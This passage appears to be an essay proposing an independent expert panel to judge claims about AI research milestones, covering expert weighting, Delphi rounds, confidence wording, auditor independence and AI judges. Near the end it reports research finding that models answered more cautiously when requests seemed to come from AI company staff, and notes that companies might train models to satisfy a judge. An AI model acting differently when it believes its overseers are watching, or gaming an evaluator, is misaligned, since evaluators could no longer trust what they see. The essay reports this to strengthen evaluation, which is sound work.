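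An evaluation body has plenty of test questions, because it runs AI systems on problems before it publishes the scores. It could ask candidates what percentage of an unpublished set a certain model solved at the first attempt, or how many of 50 AI-written proofs contained a serious error. The main drawbacks are that the test takes a day or two of each expert's time and will hurt some experts' pride, since a Fields medallist might get a weight of zero. Cooke usually publishes the experts' names and their answers without showing who gave which answers. That makes recruitment easier, but readers can't look up an individual's record.

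The test questions need numerical answers, so the weights should apply only to the panel's numbers, not to opinions such as whether a proof is beautiful. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall et al., 2026) describes a test that suits matters of opinion better. Panel candidates work through some cases that the organisers have already scored and some that are ambiguous. The organisers look at how thorough the reasoning is rather than whether the answers match their own. The risk is that they will pick people who reason the way they do.

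### Who should be on the panel

No one member is likely to know both the field and the AI system well, so the panel could have a permanent core of three or four AI researchers and a couple of forecasters. Whenever a result appears, the core would call in three or four specialists in that field from a larger pool. The specialists would answer the questions about the result, the AI researchers would go through whatever the company disclosed about the system, and the forecasters would help everyone turn opinions into probabilities. Members would say which of their answers are outside their field.

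In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs an equivalent of every role on the team that built the system. If a role has no equivalent, he says, nobody can audit that role's work.

Groups with mixed views take longer, and they may never agree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who were worried about AI to discuss it with sceptics for eight weeks. The two groups learned a lot about why they disagreed, but neither changed its forecasts much. A panel should therefore not promise unanimity.

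### Writing before talking

If Terence Tao speaks first at a meeting, the people who speak after him may add very little. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to prevent this. Participants answer anonymously in writing. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the participants answer again, usually for several rounds.

In an early experiment with the Delphi method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. This shows that the method produces agreement, but not accuracy, because nobody ever found out the right answer. Rowe and Wright reviewed better evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were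 more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two.

Some discussion is still useful because people misunderstand questions. One remark from a colleague would have corrected Tim Gowers's misunderstanding about the unit distance result. In a newer procedure called the IDEA protocol, people answer privately, discuss how their answers differ, and then answer privately again.

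A panel could do this in two or three days and publish the range of answers from both rounds. Members sometimes move towards the middle of the range without a good reason. If their estimates of the chance that a proof contains a new idea ran from 20% to 90% on Monday and from 60% to 70% on Wednesday, readers should know both ranges and which argument changed people's minds.

### Words for degrees of confidence

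In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed on the wording.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, gives such words fixed meanings:

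- Virtually certain: 99–100%
- Very likely: 90–100%
- Likely: 66–100%
- About as likely as not: 33–66%
- Unlikely: 0–33%
- Very unlikely: 0–10%
- Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%

This helps writers be consistent, but readers tend not to use the same definitions. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Someone who reads that a result is "very likely" correct may think there is a substantial chance that it is wrong. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when numbers appeared beside the words.

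The IPCC also rates the quality of the evidence, and how far experts agree about it, on a separate scale from "very low" to "very high" confidence. Specialists may find the distinction useful, but a newspaper reader could easily confuse "high confidence" with "likely". A panel on AI milestones would do better to use one scale, give a number every time, and describe the evidence in a plain sentence.

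Numbers can make a vague claim look precise. A 70% chance that a problem was "hard" means little until the panel defines "hard", for example as a problem that would have taken a good researcher more than a year to solve.

### Predictions that the panel can get wrong

Nobody can check an opinion about what a proof shows the way Lean can check the proof, but such opinions usually imply predictions about what will happen next. A panellist who thinks a result came from a general improvement in reasoning should expect the same model to do well in other fields, while one who attributes it to training on formal proofs should not. Each statement could therefore include a few dated predictions with probabilities, which somebody outside the panel would later grade with the Brier score.

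Weather forecasters have done this for decades. In a 1977 study of American forecasters, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that their stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters learn by the next day whether they were right. According to Kahneman and Klein, as summarized by Goldfarb and colleagues, expert intuition becomes reliable when a subject has learnable regularities and experts get long practice with feedback. Interpreters of AI milestones have had little feedback so far, so the predictions would train the panel as well as test it.

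A useful track record would take years to build. If the panel made 20 predictions at 80% confidence, about 16 should come true, but even a perfectly calibrated panel would get 13 or fewer right about 9% of the time. With so few predictions, readers could detect only gross overconfidence.

### Comment for reporters

A panel that takes three weeks to comment on an AI milestone will miss most of the coverage. Britain's Science Media Centre has long experience of getting expert comments to reporters quickly. It opened in London in 2002, after public alarm about the MMR vaccine and genetically modified food convinced many scientists that reporters were hearing too little from researchers. When a science story breaks, the staff ask scientists for comments and send their replies to reporters, often within hours. Reporters can get comments on a journal paper before it comes out, because journals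 share copies under embargo.

Other countries have copied the centre, which suggests that reporters want the service. But Connie St Louis, who ran the science journalism course at City University London, argued that reporters had come to rely on the comments it supplied instead of finding their own sources. Other critics have accused the centre of favouring industry, which provides some of its money, although it limits what most donors can give. An AI panel would face St Louis's complaint even if it took no money from companies, and the complaint would be stronger if the panel were good, because every newspaper would then quote the same few people.

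Quick comments also conflict with writing before talking, since a member who gives a reporter an opinion on Monday may be reluctant to change it on Wednesday. To avoid this, the panel's staff could publish a holding note within hours. In it, they would list the seven questions about a milestone, identify those that nobody outside the company can answer yet, and suggest what to ask the company. If there is a formal proof, an answer on correctness could follow in a day or two, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, and the other answers within about three weeks. Human experts needed two weeks to work through the quasi-Riemann proof, so three weeks is realistic for one important paper, but not for 722 papers.

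Embargoed copies from companies would save the panel time, but a company could refuse to provide the next one. The panel should publish any such arrangement and be ready to work without it.

### A sample statement

In an invented example, a company called Quillon announces on 1 March 2027 that its model has solved Harrow's conjecture, a graph theory problem from 1984. Quillon says the model did this alone and "can now do original research in any science". Three weeks later, the panel publishes a one-page response.

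**Panel statement on Harrow's conjecture, 22 March 2027**

*The proof is correct. It does not show that the model can do research in any science.*

| Question | Panel's answer | Confidence | What Quillon withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Yes. Three independent checkers accept the Lean proof. | Virtually certain (over 99%) | Nothing |
| Is it the problem people meant? | Yes, for finite graphs. Harrow also asked about infinite ones, which remain open. | Very likely (95%) | Nothing |
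| Is it new? | Yes, though a thesis from 2011 contains the main lemma. | Likely (85%) | Which papers the model could search |
| How hard was it? | Moderately. A good researcher who knew the lemma would need less than a year. | Likely (70%) | Nothing |
| How much did people contribute? | Quillon says that it used one prompt. We can't confirm this. | No judgement | The prompt and the records of the run |
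| How often did the system fail? | We don't know. | No judgement | The number of problems it tried |
| What does it show about other tasks? | The model can solve some other graph problems for which the main lemma already exists. | Likely (75%) | How it trained the model, and any results in other fields |

One of our eight members dissents and thinks that the step after the lemma is a major new idea and that the problem was very hard. In the first round, members' confidence in our answer on difficulty ranged from 25% to 90%.

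If Quillon lets us test its model, we give a 60% chance that the model will solve at least two of the 20 open graph problems on our website by 30 September 2027.

*Interests:* One member advised another AI company in 2025. Quillon has paid none of us and gave us no early access.

A reporter who quotes a single row still gets its caveat. "No judgement" is also different from 50%. If the panel gave a 50% chance that the model had worked alone, a reader might assume its members had looked at some evidence, when only Quillon has any.

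If Quillon later revealed that the model had solved one of 2,000 problems it was given, the panel would fill in the sixth row and lower its 60% prediction, but the answers in the first four rows would stay the same. Answering the questions separately makes it easy for the panel to correct one answer without appearing to retract the others. The last column also gives Quillon a reason to disclose more, because readers will notice if the company withholds the same information every time.

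The statement would probably annoy people on both sides. Quillon would dislike the headline, and a mathematician who has worked on the conjecture since 1984 might dislike "moderately".

### Who appoints and pays the assessors

The statement is credible only if Quillon did not pick the panel. Six AI companies are about to try the opposite arrangement, in which the company under review picks its reviewer. In the accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, each promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. In December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

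Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but his administration announced no way to enforce it. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These auditors will examine safety controls rather than the originality of proofs, but they may see records that mathematicians usually can't, such as how a company trained a model and what its staff did during a run. If their contracts allowed it, they could confirm for a panel how many attempts a model made without publishing anything secret.

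Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore accept a very narrow assignment, or review controls that it had helped to design. The complaint is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

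Two of the companies have gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices and thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord, but says they fall short of OpenAI's earlier pledge of employee-level access.

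The companies still chose these evaluators. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had said only a month earlier that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This might protect secrets, but it would make companies harder to compare and each evaluator more dependent on a single client.

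Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to like the people there. Chiodo points out that they get a badge and a desk and go for Friday drinks with the staff. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In September the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter that set conditions for embedded evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

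There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters how auditors are appointed and paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment there. For a random group of factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had somebody else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Repeating a judgement about an AI system is also far harder than measuring smoke a second time.

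AI companies could adopt something similar by paying into a common fund that a separate body controls. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a shared standards body to test models. Demis Hassabis had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. If a separate body controlled the funding, no single company could dismiss an assessor it disliked, though the industry as a whole might still influence that body.

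An expert panel would need less money than the auditors, since most of its work is reading. It could avoid company funding altogether and publish terms such as these:

- The evaluation body appoints members for fixed terms and pays them all the same fee, whatever they conclude.
- Members declare payments, job offers and early access from the past three years, and sit out any case in which they have a direct stake.
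- A company may see a statement before publication only to correct facts, and the panel publishes any correction it asks for.
- Any member may add a signed dissent.
- Confidentiality agreements cover named items and have an end date.

A panel should remove direct interests where it can and use disclosure for those that remain, because disclosure alone can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath is a reason to settle terms on interests and disclosure before anyone starts work.

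### Objections

Most experts who understand both a field and AI have ties to AI companies, and a strict rule against such ties might leave the panel with people who know little about current models. Drug regulators have a similar problem. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. At 73% of them, at least one participant had declared a conflict of interest, but excluding those people would not have changed the outcome of any vote. This suggests that a panel can tolerate a few minor ties if most members have none. The finding is less reassuring about a tie that every member shares, such as a hope that the company will consult them again.

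A consensus statement can also omit the possibilities that matter most. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out possible rapid changes in how the ice sheets flow, because scientists did not understand them well enough to agree on a number. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that policymakers also need to hear about extreme possibilities on which experts can't agree. The sample statement would have the same fault if it gave only the 70%. Printing the dissent and the first-round range largely solves this, though it makes the page messier.

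Many people would rather hear from Tao than from a committee, and they have some reason to. They can watch him explain things and change his mind, while a committee's report often reads as if nobody in particular wrote it. A panel could have named members take turns presenting its statements and answering questions. If Tao were a member, the panel would gain from his reputation, and readers would learn whether seven other people had separately reached the same view.

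A harder objection to answer is that AI systems will produce more than any panel can read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) discusses the same problem for methods that explain how an AI model reached a decision. Because AI output has grown much faster than the time experts have to review it, the paper recommends choosing examples deliberately, for instance where the risks are highest, and grouping similar cases together.

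Random samples also help. Suppose a company releases 722 papers and 10% of them contain a serious error. A panel that reads 30 papers at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the flawed ones. If it finds none, it can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 10%, but it still won't know which of the other 692 papers are sound. The most important paper probably won't be in the sample, so the panel would have to read it separately.

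Sanchez and Yu also recommend blinded reviews that include negative controls, which are examples that should fail. When biologists reviewed possible interactions between genes in heart disease, the researchers mixed an algorithm's best candidates with middling and random ones, and did not tell the biologists which were which. A panel could do the same with short proofs by people, proofs by AI systems and proofs with a deliberate mistake. It could then check whether reviewers call a proof routine when they think a machine wrote it and elegant when they think a person did.

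### AI systems as judges

An obvious response to too much AI-written work is to have AI systems read it. Goldfarb and colleagues describe how to build an AI judge for this. They interview experts about particular examples, write down the standards the experts seem to use, and have other experts label a set of cases by those standards. They then adjust the judge until its labels match the experts' about as well as the experts' match each other, or until it stops improving.

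They tested this on AI systems' answers about the news. On two measures of source quality, agreement between two experts was 0.83 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge's F1 scores against the experts' consensus were 0.81 and 0.97. An F1 score combines the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A judge that found 81 of 100 unreliable sources and wrongly flagged 19 good ones would score 0.81. On neutrality, the experts' agreement was 0.72 and the judge's F1 score was 0.86. Frontier models without this calibration did much worse on source quality.

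All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, the company that builds these judges, which is a reason to trust the results slightly less. A bigger problem is that spotting a bad source is much easier than deciding whether a proof contains a new idea, a question on which experts may disagree. When Forum AI's experts still disagree after consulting a larger group, they decide by majority vote. This gives the judge a clear answer to learn, but it removes the disagreement that an expert panel should publish.

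An AI judge would be more useful for narrower jobs. It could check whether the theorem in each Lean file matches the main theorem of the paper, compare a press release with the manuscript, search for older solutions, and pick out the papers that most need a specialist. People could check a sample of these answers fairly quickly. Companies might still train their models to satisfy the judge, which is why Forum AI does not publish its test questions.

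Letting AI systems assess claims about AI also brings back the problem of independence. A judge that runs on the announcing company's model is not independent, and one that runs on a competitor's model is not much better. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, which the chatbots that Emily Riehl tried did not.

Models may also respond differently to different people. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when a request appeared to come from an AI company's staff. A panel should therefore remove names from anything it gives to an AI judge.

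Unlike Lean's newest kernels, a judge of originality has no formal proof of its reliability. So the panel would have to treat an AI judge as Cooke treats an expert, by testing it on questions with known answers and giving it no weight on the kinds of question where it does badly.
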